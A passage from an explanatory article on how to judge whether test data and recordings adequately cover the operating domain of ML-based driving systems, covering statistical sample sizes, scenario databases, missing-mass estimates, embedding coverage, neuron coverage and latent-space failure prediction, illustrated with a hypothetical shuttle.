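α is the accepted risk of rejecting a system whose failure rate is really p, as hoped, and β is the accepted risk of approving one whose failure rate is really p₀. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5% and both risks at 5%, the testers need about 3,130 tests. If p₀ is one in a million and p is again half of p₀, they need about 31.5 million.

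The number of cells does not appear in the formula, so the 3,130 tests are enough whether the domain has 2,880 cells or ten billion. This approach therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality. However, the result is only an average over the domain, and it's valid only if the PEON's probabilities are right.

Wiesbrock also gives a simpler rule, n ≥ (z ÷ d)² × the observed failure rate, where d is the acceptable margin of error. If no test has failed, the observed rate is zero and the formula requires no tests, so testers have to assume a failure rate before they start.

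An average can also hide worse performance for one group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a train that must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million and the train meets the requirement, although it misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. He concludes that testers must establish the rate for each group separately, using tests drawn from the PEON with the group held fixed. Each group then needs the full number of tests.

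### Balanced or representative?

Representative sets contain few or no examples of rare conditions, so developers often add difficult cases on purpose, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did with their scenarios. The extreme version is a balanced set, with the same number of examples in every cell. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) instead uses "balanced" to mean data that match the real distribution.

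A balanced set gives an inaccurate estimate of average performance. Suppose the shuttle that fails in 10% of trips in snow and 0.1% of others makes 5% of its trips in snow. Its true failure rate is about 0.6%, but testers who ran equal numbers of tests in clear weather, rain, fog and snow would measure 2.6%. The balanced set does give them much better evidence about snow, because a quarter of its tests are in snow instead of 5%.

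One remedy is to keep two test sets, one representative of use and one balanced or deliberately difficult. Developers use the first to estimate the failure rate in service, and the second to look for weaknesses and measure the failure rate in each rare condition. They judge only the first against the target distribution, because the second is meant to diverge from it. They can also add rare cases to the second without changing the proportions in the first.

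The other remedy is reweighting, which would have corrected the scores for dogs and cats. For the shuttle, reweighting the balanced tests gives 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. Wiesbrock proposes reweighting existing test results too, by assigning each test to its cell in the PEON. He points out that labelling old tests is easier than developing a new representative set, but that testers must then recalculate the statistical significance.

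Reweighting reduces precision. With the weather shares from the small table, and similar failure rates in all four conditions, 1,000 balanced tests are about as precise, once reweighted, as 575 representative ones. The loss can be worse when a condition has few tests. If the shuttle has only two recordings in snow and snow is 5% of service, each recording has a weight of 2.5%, so a single failure raises the estimated failure rate by 2.5 percentage points.

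Reweighting also corrects only the proportions between cells. If all of the shuttle's snow tests took place on one afternoon with light flurries, weighting them correctly would still give the developers no evidence about a blizzard.

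## How can one tell that enough driving has been recorded?

The shuttle's recordings may contain no blizzards because blizzards never happen on its routes, or because the developers stopped recording too soon. Several research groups have proposed rules for deciding when to stop. Most rules require a count of how often each type of event has occurred, so developers must first divide the continuous recordings into events.

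### Turning driving into scenarios

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, keeps a scenario database called StreetWise, with driving situations from Europe, Asia and the US. *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019), a master's thesis written at TNO, describes how it works. Cars with cameras, radar and GPS record the positions and speeds of the vehicles around them. Software then splits each vehicle's movement into activities, such as accelerating, braking or cruising. A scenario is a stretch of time in which one of the vehicles carries out a manoeuvre, together with the road layout, the weather and any other traffic that matters to the recording car. Scenarios can overlap, since the car ahead may brake while another car is cutting in. The database stores numbers that describe each scenario, such as the highest sideways speed in a lane change, and groups similar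 scenarios into categories such as "vehicle ahead brakes".

Developers use the categories to generate tests. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, explain why replaying the recordings is not enough. Suppose one version of the software changes lane into a recorded gap and comes too close to another car. The next version keeps a longer distance, so it stays in its lane. The same recording no longer tests a lane change, so each version needs new tests in every category. If the database lacks a category, developers will not generate tests for it.

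### Covering the domain and covering the recordings

De Gelder and colleagues separate two questions. Type I coverage measures whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the ODD. Their metric for this is the one described earlier, which counts how often each tag occurs with each category. Type II coverage measures whether the scenarios account for what is in the recordings. They propose three metrics for it:

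Time coverage(n) = sum over all instants of min(n, M(t)) ÷ (n × number of instants)

Actor coverage = relevant road users who are in at least one scenario ÷ all relevant road users

Actor-over-time coverage = the average, over all relevant road users, of the share of their relevant time that they spend in a scenario

M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at time t. Developers decide which actors are relevant, for example everyone who comes within 10 metres of the shuttle. If a cyclist stays within that distance for 20 seconds and is in a scenario for five of them, the cyclist counts fully towards actor coverage but only 25% towards actor-over-time coverage.

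The score of about 75% given earlier for the German motorway data is time coverage with n = 1. On the same data, actor coverage was 100% for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead. It was lower with a limit of 15 metres, because in a traffic jam the second vehicle ahead can be that close, and none of the ten categories gives it a main role. The score fell much further when de Gelder and colleagues included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind, because the categories mostly describe what happens in front. Developers can see from the metric that their categories leave out the second vehicle ahead, but they can't tell from it whether that vehicle matters to the system.

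A database can do well on one type of coverage and badly on the other. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two very general categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would cover every instant of any recording. Type II coverage by time would be 100% even if all the driving took place in sunshine, while Type I coverage of the weather would be poor. The reverse happens if a database has only a few common categories. Every tag might occur with "vehicle ahead brakes", even though the recordings contain many events that no category describes.

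Improving one score can lower the other. With n = 100 and all 18 tags, the published counts give a Type I score of 96.6%. Almost all of the shortfall from 100% comes from two rare categories in which the recording car changes lane. Deleting them would raise the Type I score to nearly 100%, but Type II coverage could only fall or stay the same, because fewer categories would describe the same driving.

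Errors in the software that finds the scenarios also affect Type II coverage. The score rises if the software detects manoeuvres that never happened and falls if it misses real ones. A low score therefore needs investigation before more driving is recorded.

In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether these counts predict how well a system drives, using recordings from Singapore and Boston. They looked for nine patterns in each snapshot, such as approaching an intersection, and counted how often each combination of patterns occurred in the Singapore data. They multiplied this coverage, capped at 1, by a factor that falls as the scene becomes more complex, and called the result competence. They trained a route-planning network on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston.

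Competence had a correlation of only about −0.1 with the network's errors, so it explained about 1% of their variation. The share of badly wrong predictions even rose at first as competence increased. This is weak support for using coverage to predict performance, though the experiment does not isolate coverage, because the competence score also depends on complexity. Nine patterns is also a small set, and about 2% of the Boston snapshots and 3% of the Singapore ones matched none of them, including one in which the car seemed to be in a car park.

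### How long to wait for the last type

Hauer and colleagues treat the question of when to stop as a coupon collector's problem. A collector buys packets that each contain one random football picture, and wants to know how many packets it takes to get the full set. Progress is fast at first and slow at the end. If all 2,880 of the shuttle's cells are equally likely, the first recording always fills a new cell, but once only one cell is empty, each recording has a 1 in 2,880 chance of filling it. Adding up the average waits gives

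2,880 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,880) ≈ 24,600 recordings

Filling half of the cells takes about 2,000 recordings, and filling the last one takes another 2,880 on average. The developers need about 31,500 recordings to have a 95% chance of filling every cell.

The average number of recordings needed to fill every cell is lowest when all cells are equally likely. If only 1% of recordings are in snow, and the 720 snow cells are equally likely within that 1%, filling them takes about 515,000 recordings on average. If a single cell has a probability of one in a million, filling that cell alone takes a million recordings on average.

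These figures are valid only if the developers have listed every type they are waiting for. To check whether the list is complete, Hauer and colleagues add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability and scale down the probabilities of the known types so that the total stays at one. They then use a simulation to calculate how many recordings are needed to see every type, including the imaginary one, with a chosen confidence. If the developers have more recordings than that and no new type has appeared, they can stop.

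In three of the four examples, a missing type with a probability of one in 1,000 required about 3,000 recordings for 95% confidence and 4,600 for 99%. A probability of one in 10,000 required about ten times as many. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, because the chance of not recording a one-in-1,000 type in 2,995 recordings is 0.999 to the power of 2,995, or about 5%. The fourth example had 30 known types, the rarest with a probability of one in 10,000, and required about 46,000 recordings even for a missing type with a probability of one in 1,000. It required more because the simulation runs until every rare known type has turned up again. Developers don't need those extra recordings to find the missing type, since they already know about the others.

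Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four sets of probabilities, so those three illustrate the method but are not measurements of traffic. The developers also have to choose the probability of the missing type, which means deciding how rare a type must be before they are willing to miss it.

The developers can also finalize their list of types and then make 3,000 new, independent recordings. If every recording fits a type on the list, they can be 95% confident that all the missing types together, however many there are, make up less than 0.1% of driving.

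### The chance that the next recording is new

Developers can also estimate the missing share from the recordings they already have. The simplest approach, treating the observed shares as the true probabilities, does not work because it leaves no probability for unseen types, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains.

The statistician I. J. Good published a better method in 1953, which he developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. If n is the number of recordings and f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once, then

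Chance that the next recording shows a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

If 40 of 10,000 recordings are the only one of their type, the chance that the next recording will be of a new type is about 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%. This is because a recording removed at random from the 10,000 has a 0.4% chance of being one of the 40, and only then would its type be missing from the other 9,999. The next recording is in much the same position as the one removed.

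If each recording has a 0.4% chance of showing something not yet in the database, and a fleet of shuttles makes 1,000 recordings a day, about four of the first day's recordings will show something new.

The Good-Turing estimate also extends to types that have been recorded only a few times. Suppose 25 other types occur twice each and 15 occur three times. The estimated chance that the next recording belongs to a type seen fewer than three times is (40 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 15) ÷ 10,000 = 1.35%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this idea to machine learning, where a model may need a minimum number of examples of each condition to be reliable.

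The estimate has a margin of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error, for the least favourable set of probabilities, is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. With 10,000 recordings this is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate itself, although most real distributions should be kinder. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit that holds whatever the probabilities are:

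Unseen share ≤ f₁ ÷ n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ n)

δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With δ = 5%, the second term is about 5.1 percentage points, so the developers can be 95% confident only that the unseen share is below 5.5%. Reducing the second term to 0.1 points would take about 25.5 million recordings.

The limit also applies only if the developers fixed the sample size in advance. If they check after every batch and stop as soon as the figure looks good, they are more likely to stop on a figure that is good only by chance. The paper's correction for repeated checks replaces 4 ÷ δ with 4H ÷ δ, where H is the number of checks. With 100 checks, the limit rises from 5.5% to 7.6%.

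A fresh set of recordings gives a much tighter result. If the developers fix the list of types, make another 10,000 independent recordings, and find that 40 of them fit no type on the list, the estimate is again 0.4%, but the 95% upper limit is only about 0.52%. This takes twice as much driving. The developers can then use the unseen share to bound the risk of failure, but only with further assumptions about what happens in the unseen types.

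### When the estimate is wrong

The estimate assumes that the recordings are independent, but driving data rarely are. In Braat and colleagues' Singapore data, 287 snapshots show the car on a roundabout. The snapshots are half a second apart, so they amount to less than two and a half minutes of driving. A situation that the cars met only once can appear hundreds of times in the data. It then no longer counts as a type seen once, which makes the estimate too low. Counting each trip or separate encounter as one recording reduces the problem.

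The definitions of the types also have to stay fixed, because the 0.4% depends on them, just as cell coverage depends on the bins. If the developers describe each recording in enough detail, all 10,000 will be of different types, and the estimated chance of something new will be 100%. If they use a single type called "driving", the estimate will be zero.

Traffic also has to stay the same. Summer recordings cannot be used to tell how much is missing in winter, and nobody could have predicted electric scooters from recordings made before they arrived. Hauer and colleagues make a similar assumption for their method. As examples of differences between places, they give Germany's rule that drivers keep to the right-hand lane where possible, and the separate bicycle lanes in many European cities, compared with the mostly mixed traffic in India.

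Labelling errors push the estimate the other way. For example, a sensor fault can record a vehicle that isn't there and create a type that occurs only once, which raises the estimated chance of seeing something new.

### A quarter of the types, but almost nothing new

Celin's case study shows that two reasonable answers can differ widely. Twenty drivers drove a fixed 46-kilometre route near Amersfoort in the Netherlands, by day and in dry weather. Celin divided the road around the car into 12 positions (three lanes and four distance bands, up to 15 metres ahead and behind) and defined a type as an arrangement of vehicles over these positions. With at most six vehicles, there are 2,510 arrangements.

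| | Up to 3 vehicles | Up to 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Possible arrangements | 299 | 2,510 |
| Arrangements seen | 294 (98%) | 616 (25%) |
| Arrangements seen exactly once | 5 | 163 |
| Estimated total, from three formulas | 295 to 307 | 1,182 to 4,494 |

The data contain 23,412 items, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item shows a new arrangement of up to six vehicles is 163 ÷ 23,412, or about 0.7%. The chance can be this low even though the database has only a quarter of the arrangements, because the missing ones are rare. If the 1,894 missing arrangements share 0.7% of the probability, an average one turns up once in about 270,000 items. Some may never occur on this route.

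To estimate how often the shuttle will meet something unfamiliar, a developer needs the 0.7%. The 25% is more useful for deciding which situations to simulate, because a rare arrangement, such as a car boxed in on all sides, may be dangerous.

Celin also tried three formulas for estimating the total number of arrangements without using the known figure of 2,510. The formulas come from biologists' attempts to count species, including ones that nobody has caught. They use the number of types seen once, twice and so on, and correct for some types being much more common than others. With up to three vehicles, all three formulas came close to the true total of 299. With up to six, the estimates of the share of arrangements already seen ranged from 13.5% to 51%. The formulas therefore worked well only where the data were already nearly complete.

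Celin found that the number of vehicle arrangements seen only once can be used to tell whether more driving is needed. For arrangements of up to three vehicles, that number had fallen close to zero by the end of the data. For up to six, it was still rising, which suggests that more driving should have been recorded.

### Has the distribution settled?

A database can contain every category and still have too few examples to show how each one varies. To choose realistic tests, the shuttle's developers need to know how hard vehicles ahead usually brake and how hard they sometimes brake.

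In 2019, de Gelder and others at TNO proposed a method for judging whether enough driving has been recorded. They estimate the distribution of a parameter, such as braking strength, by placing a small bump at each recorded value and adding up the bumps (kernel density estimation). The error is the squared difference between this curve and the true one, added up over the whole range. Because the true curve is unknown, they estimate the expected error with an approximation that holds for large samples. The error shrinks as recordings accumulate, and developers can stop recording when it is small enough.

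For one parameter, the error of a well-tuned curve falls roughly in proportion to n^(−4/5), so ten times as much data reduces it to about 16% of its original size. For six parameters estimated together, the exponent is −2/5, and ten times as much data reduces the error only to about 40%. Researchers therefore often treat the parameters as independent, according to de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*. The estimate then needs less data, but it no longer captures how parameters combine, such as high speed with a short gap.

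Their survey describes two measures that Hartjen and colleagues (2020) used to look for saturation, the point at which more data add little new information. One uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the distribution estimated from all the data with that estimated from only part of them. A value near zero means that the later recordings changed the estimate little. The other counts the different sequences of manoeuvres in the data, a number that should level off as the data grow.

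The survey notes that none of these measures is a percentage, so it is hard to say what value is good enough. Glasmacher and colleagues (2023) get a percentage by treating each scenario as a small region in the space of possible parameter values. They measure the total volume the regions cover, fit a curve to its growth, and use the curve to predict the limit of that growth. The percentage depends on the shape of the curve they chose, and it reaches 100% only with infinite data.

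The more serious weakness is that a distribution can settle without being the right one. If Celin's drivers had repeated the same dry 46-kilometre route for another year, the distributions would have settled well but would still describe only that route in dry weather. Adding up squared errors also gives most weight to common values, so the curve for braking strength can look settled when the data contain only two emergency stops, the events the shuttle's tests most need.

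### What else a database needs

The 2025 survey, which TNO led as part of a European vehicle safety project, distinguishes six properties that people often confuse when they ask whether a database is good enough.

| Property | What it measures | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a scenario's description contains everything needed to analyse it | Does the record of a cyclist include the cyclist's speed? |
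| Coverage | How much of the ODD the scenarios include | Are there scenarios in fog? |
| Criticality | How dangerous a scenario is | How many seconds remain before a collision? |
| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ from one another | Are 50 braking scenarios nearly identical? |
| Exposure | How often a scenario occurs in real traffic | How many cyclists cross the shuttle's path per hour? |
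| Complexity | How demanding a scenario is for a driver or system | How many road users are moving, and how fast? |

The survey uses "completeness" for the description of a single scenario, whereas EASA uses it for a whole data set. Whether a description is complete depends on the system. The survey's example is the colour of the vehicle ahead, which matters only if the system's response depends on it.

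Separating the properties helps because recording more driving improves some of them much faster than others. In the German motorway data, 43% of the scenarios are a vehicle cruising ahead, and only 0.3% are merges into an occupied lane. If the researchers recorded as much driving again, they could expect about 102,000 more cruising scenarios and 800 more merges. Their estimate of exposure would improve, but most of the new scenarios would be easy and much like the old ones.

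Developers can also create the missing scenarios. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), an article that the driverless-vehicle company Nuro published about its own work, shows a synthetic scene generated from a plain-language description to fill a gap in coverage. The article is evidence of how one company approaches the problem, but not of how well the approach works.

A generated blizzard can fill an empty cell and give the shuttle a useful test. But the developers must leave it out of the counts they use to decide when to stop recording, because they chose it rather than encountered it on the road. If they added one generated copy of each of the 40 types they had seen only once, every type would occur at least twice, and the Good-Turing estimate would drop from 0.4% to zero without any more driving.

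## Can coverage be measured in a neural network's internal representation?

Every count so far has depended on a list that people wrote, whether of cells, scenario categories or arrangements of vehicles. Camera images differ in ways these lists leave out, such as the colour of a cyclist's jacket, a reflection in a shop window or the clutter behind a bus stop. The shuttle's neural network may therefore represent two recordings from the same cell quite differently, which makes it risky to let one test stand for the whole cell.

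A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number is the output, or activation, of a unit called a neuron, and the list that a chosen layer produces is the image's embedding. Images that the network treats alike tend to have similar embeddings, so testers can measure how much of the embedding space their tests reach. Stefani and colleagues point out that filling every cell does not guarantee good coverage of that space. Situations with different meanings can have nearly the same embedding, and similar situations can have very different ones.

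### Which recorded images have a test nearby?

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two measures for comparing sets of embeddings. They wanted to judge computer-generated images against real ones, but testers can use the same measures to compare test images with recorded driving. The recorded images are the reference points. Around each one, draw a circle (a sphere, if there are more than two dimensions) that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference points. Then

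Coverage = reference points with at least one test point in their circle ÷ number of reference points

Density = sum over all test points of the number of circles that contain them ÷ (k × number of test points)

Coverage falls when the tests miss some kinds of recorded image. Density is high when the tests lie where recorded images are crowded together.

Suppose the shuttle's network had an embedding of only two numbers, one for the amount of traffic and one for darkness. The developers have four recorded images and two daytime tests.

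| Image | Traffic | Darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded A, quiet day | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded B, busy day | 4 | 0 |
| Recorded C, quiet night | 1 | 10 |
| Recorded D, busy night | 5 | 10 |
| Test P, by day | 1 | 0 |
| Test Q, by day | 5 | 0 |

With k = 1, every circle has a radius of 4, because A and B are each other's nearest neighbours and so are C and D. Test P is in the circles of A and B, and test Q is only in B's. The tests cover two of the four recorded images, so coverage is 50%. Density is 3 ÷ (1 × 2) = 1.5.

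With k = 2, the second-nearest neighbour of each night image is a day image, so every circle grows to a radius of about 10.05. The distances from P to C and from Q to D are both exactly 10, which is less than the radius, so coverage rises to 100% even though nobody has tested the shuttle at night.

The choice of embedding can have the same effect. Suppose another network gives darkness a tenth of the weight, so the night images have a darkness of 1 instead of 10.

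| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First embedding | coverage 50%, density 1.5 | coverage 100%, density 1.5 |
| Embedding that plays down darkness | coverage 100%, density 2.0 | coverage 100%, density 1.25 |

A network that works equally well by day and night might reasonably give darkness little weight in its embeddings. But a network that fails to detect a cyclist in the dark may give an image of that cyclist almost the same embedding as an empty road. An ordinary test on an empty road would then count as covering the image of the cyclist, and the coverage score would hide the failure that testers most need to find.

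Developers have some guidance on k. If N reference points and M test points come from the same distribution, Naeem and colleagues show that

Expected coverage = 1 − [(N − 1) × … × (N − k)] ÷ [(M + N − 1) × … × (M + N − k)]

When M and N are equal and large, expected coverage is close to 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 50% for k = 1 and 96.9% for k = 5. The recommended settings are k = 5 and 10,000 points in each set. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, so adding dimensions doesn't change the expected score, but changing the number of tests does. At k = 5, a perfectly representative set of 1,000 tests has an expected coverage of only about 38% when compared with 10,000 recorded images. Developers should compare their score with this expected value instead of 100%.

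Rare conditions remain a problem even with k = 5. If the recordings contain only five images of fog, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each one is an image without fog. The circles around the fog images therefore extend into other conditions, and a test without fog may fall inside them. The metric is easiest to satisfy for the conditions with the fewest recordings.

The measures behaved as intended on artificial data. Naeem and colleagues made a reference set with ten clusters of points and gradually moved the points of a second set into one of those clusters. Coverage fell steadily, while recall, an older measure, hardly changed until 90% of the points were in that cluster. Coverage can therefore reveal a test set that contains every condition but has too much of one.

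The dependence on the embedding was much larger. Naeem and colleagues scored computer-generated recordings of spoken digits by turning the sounds into images and embedding them with each of two networks. Coverage was 0.020 with a network trained on ordinary photographs and 0.653 with an untrained network with random weights. They consider the higher figure more sensible because the generated recordings did include a variety of digits, which they could judge only by listening. A shuttle developer with 10,000 embeddings of street scenes has no equally easy way to tell which of two scores is right.

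Density also becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows, according to *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024).

Both measures also define coverage relative to the recorded images, so if the shuttle's recordings contain no blizzard, the tests can reach full coverage without one.

### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The measure imitates code coverage, with neurons in place of lines of code. The justification was that each neuron tends to detect one feature, so a test set that activates more neurons would exercise more of what the network has learned.

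*DeepXplore* found neuron coverage much better than code coverage at showing how thorough a test set was. Code coverage is a weak baseline, because a network runs essentially the same code for every image. With an activation threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

Other researchers refined the count. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts test activations outside that range.

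Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, tested how these counts respond to difficult inputs. For each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), they started with 10,000 ordinary test images and added 5,000 adversarial ones, which have tiny alterations designed to make a network fail.

| Measure | MNIST, before and after | CIFAR-10, before and after |
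|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 42.7% → 45.5% | 26.2% → 27.0% |
| k-multisection coverage (1,000 sections) | 68.4% → 77.4% | 28.8% → 34.4% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 6.5% → 43.5% | 6.6% → 24.8% |

Adding thousands of adversarial images, which were made to cause errors, hardly changed neuron coverage. A developer using that measure to choose tests would have seen little reason to include them. The finer measures responded more strongly, but this shows only that they detect unusual activations, because adversarial images are not a sample of what a shuttle meets on the road.

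Later work was more critical. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title, where robustness means resistance to such altered inputs. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, summarised recent research as showing little correlation between neuron coverage and the quality of a test suite. Wiesbrock accepts that measures of a network's structure can indicate systematic errors, but raises the more basic objection that they do not address whether the system is valid for its intended use.

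### A coverage score that can fall

Yuan and colleagues proposed a replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no thresholds or bins. For each layer, it measures how widely the neurons' activations vary and how much they vary together, then adds up the results over all layers.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC is not a proper coverage measure, because adding a test can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set still contains the first two tests.

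Yuan and colleagues had suggested updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the method ignores +5 and −5, and the score stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, it keeps all four tests and the score ends at 62.5. In the 2026 experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

Like distance driven, NLC has no maximum, so developers can't convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues attribute this to NLC's avoidance of thresholds and bins. Bins discard detail, but they also provide the finite list needed to calculate a percentage. The researchers suggest that a measure based on volume might avoid bins without these faults, though it could be hard to compute.

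Researchers also disagree about how to judge such measures. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of adversarial images should score higher than an ordinary test set because it reveals more faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that a set of only edge cases may reveal many faults while covering little of the domain. They are right that coverage and fault detection are different, but this makes the case for a coverage measure harder to test, because a weak correlation with faults no longer clearly counts against it. Its supporters then need to name another benefit and measure that.

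### How far is a test from the training data?

Kim, Feldt and Yoo objected that neuron counts give little information about any single image. They proposed two versions of surprise adequacy, a score of how unusual an input is compared with the training data.

The likelihood-based score is the negative logarithm of a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely the training data's activations surround those of the new input. The score is therefore high where training data are sparse.

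The distance-based score is for networks that sort inputs into classes:

Surprise = distance from the new input to the nearest training input of the same predicted class ÷ distance from that training input to the nearest one of any other class

Suppose the shuttle's network classifies an image as a cyclist. The nearest training image with the same classification is 3 units away, and that training image is 6 units from the nearest image of another class. The surprise is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. If the new image were 9 units from the same training image, the surprise would be 1.5. This version doesn't work for a network that outputs a steering angle, because such a network has no classes.

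To turn the scores into coverage, testers choose an upper limit, divide the range from zero to that limit into equal buckets, and calculate the share of buckets that contain at least one test. Full coverage means the tests range from very familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones.

Some evidence links surprise to errors. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo added test images from least to most surprising, accuracy fell. They also used the surprise scores to choose 100 images for extra training. Choosing from the whole range of surprise gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons with narrower ranges, where about six would be expected if the range made no difference. Some of the gains were modest in absolute terms. In one case, accuracy on altered digits was about 16% with the narrowest range and under 30% with the widest.

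The results again depended on which layer supplied the embedding. The researchers measured how well surprise separates adversarial images from ordinary ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one kind of alteration to the digits, the likelihood-based score had an AUROC of 0.996 in one layer but only 0.38 in the last hidden layer, where the altered images usually scored as less surprising than ordinary ones. For the photographs, an early layer detected one kind of alteration better than a late layer did (0.93 against 0.63) but detected another kind worse (0.79 against almost 1).

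Surprise scores also have no natural upper limit, because an input can always be stranger. Kim, Feldt and Yoo note that a very surprising image may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to a network that classifies animals. They chose the upper limits for the likelihood-based score by hand, at 2,000 for the digits, 100 for the photographs, and 150 and 5 for two steering networks. If no test scores above 1,000, a limit of 2,000 keeps coverage at or below 50% however many tests there are. Halving the limit raises that maximum to 100% without any new tests.

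### Counting combinations of learned features

Dola and colleagues proposed input distribution coverage (IDC), which again measures coverage against a finite list. *TEASMA* (2023) describes how it works. A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each training image into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image. Its training encourages each number to correspond to one feature, such as the thickness of a handwritten stroke. Testers then divide each number's range into partitions and count t-way combinations of these partitions, as they would for weather and road type.

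IDC counts only images that resemble the autoencoder's training data, which prevents testers from raising the score with meaningless images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) found that none of the test-generation techniques it reviewed check whether their images follow the training distribution. However, if the shuttle's training data contain no snow, IDC may not count test images with snow, and the tests could reach 100% coverage without any.

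The calculation does not use the tested network either. Two shuttles with different networks would get the same score from the same tests, even if one fails whenever a cyclist wears black. IDC therefore measures variety in the images and does not show whether the tested network represents images in one cell similarly.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues say that IDC correlates strongly with fault detection and complements measures based on the tested network's internals. But developers still have to choose the autoencoder and the value of t. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that runs IDC, surprise adequacy, neuron coverage and several other measures through one interface. They built it because researchers had released most of these measures as separate prototypes that are hard to install, reproduce and compare. The tool makes a fair comparison easier, but the paper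 does not include one. Users have to supply their own trained autoencoder for IDC.

### Do unusual embeddings predict failures?

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether the internal state of driving networks can be used to predict their errors. It studied LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the surrounding lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds.

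For each system, they fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training embeddings and scored new images by how improbable their embeddings were. This score is close to the likelihood-based version of surprise. They also trained small networks to predict failures directly, using either the embeddings or only information available outside the system, such as the lanes LaneSegNet drew. For VAD, this outside information was the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command.

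LaneSegNet's output counted as a failure if the lanes it drew were off by more than 0.5 metres on average. A path planned by VAD counted as a failure if it deviated from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average or introduced a collision. Each figure in the table is an AUROC, which here is the chance that a failure scores higher than a success.

| Basis of the prediction | LaneSegNet | VAD |
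|---|---|---|
| Unusual camera-image embedding | 0.64–0.68 | 0.50 |
| Unusual embedding of the scene from above | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Network trained on embeddings | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Network trained on outside information | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Network trained on both | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Unusual embeddings gave some warning of errors in the lane map. The 16% of images that the scene embedding flagged as high-risk had an average error of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the rest. For the planner VAD, the same method was no better than guessing, or barely better. A planner can evidently fail in scenes that look familiar, and tests chosen to fill sparse regions of its embedding space would not be especially likely to expose those failures.

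A network trained on VAD embeddings reached 0.84, so the embeddings contained useful information. But that network used embeddings from a planning layer, while the scores for unusual embeddings came from earlier layers, so the difference between 0.53 and 0.84 reflects both the choice of layer and the choice of method. The difference was smaller for LaneSegNet (0.73 against 0.77), where the same scene embedding was available to both methods.

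Adding embeddings to the outside information produced no statistically clear improvement for either system. Part of VAD's high score from outside information is expected, because the planned path helps define the failure. Advani and colleagues therefore also tested failures that depend on things the outside information leaves out. For paths that came within 1 metre of another road user, embeddings and outside information both scored about 0.70. For paths that touched the edge of the road, outside information did slightly better (0.82 against 0.78).

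They also found that a method can score well by detecting a simple condition. For paths whose final direction was wrong by more than 10 degrees, the driving command alone scored 0.80, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among strongly curved paths, every method performed close to chance. In this test, the sophisticated scores mostly reflected whether the car was turning, which an ordinary attribute list would have recorded.

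The study covers only two systems, uses recorded driving in which the planner's choices don't affect what happens next, and excludes lanes the system failed to detect from its LaneSegNet measure. It also tests warnings about individual images, not coverage scores for whole test sets. Even so, it weakens the main argument for embedding coverage, that gaps in the embedding space are good places to look for failures.

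### Connecting embeddings to named conditions

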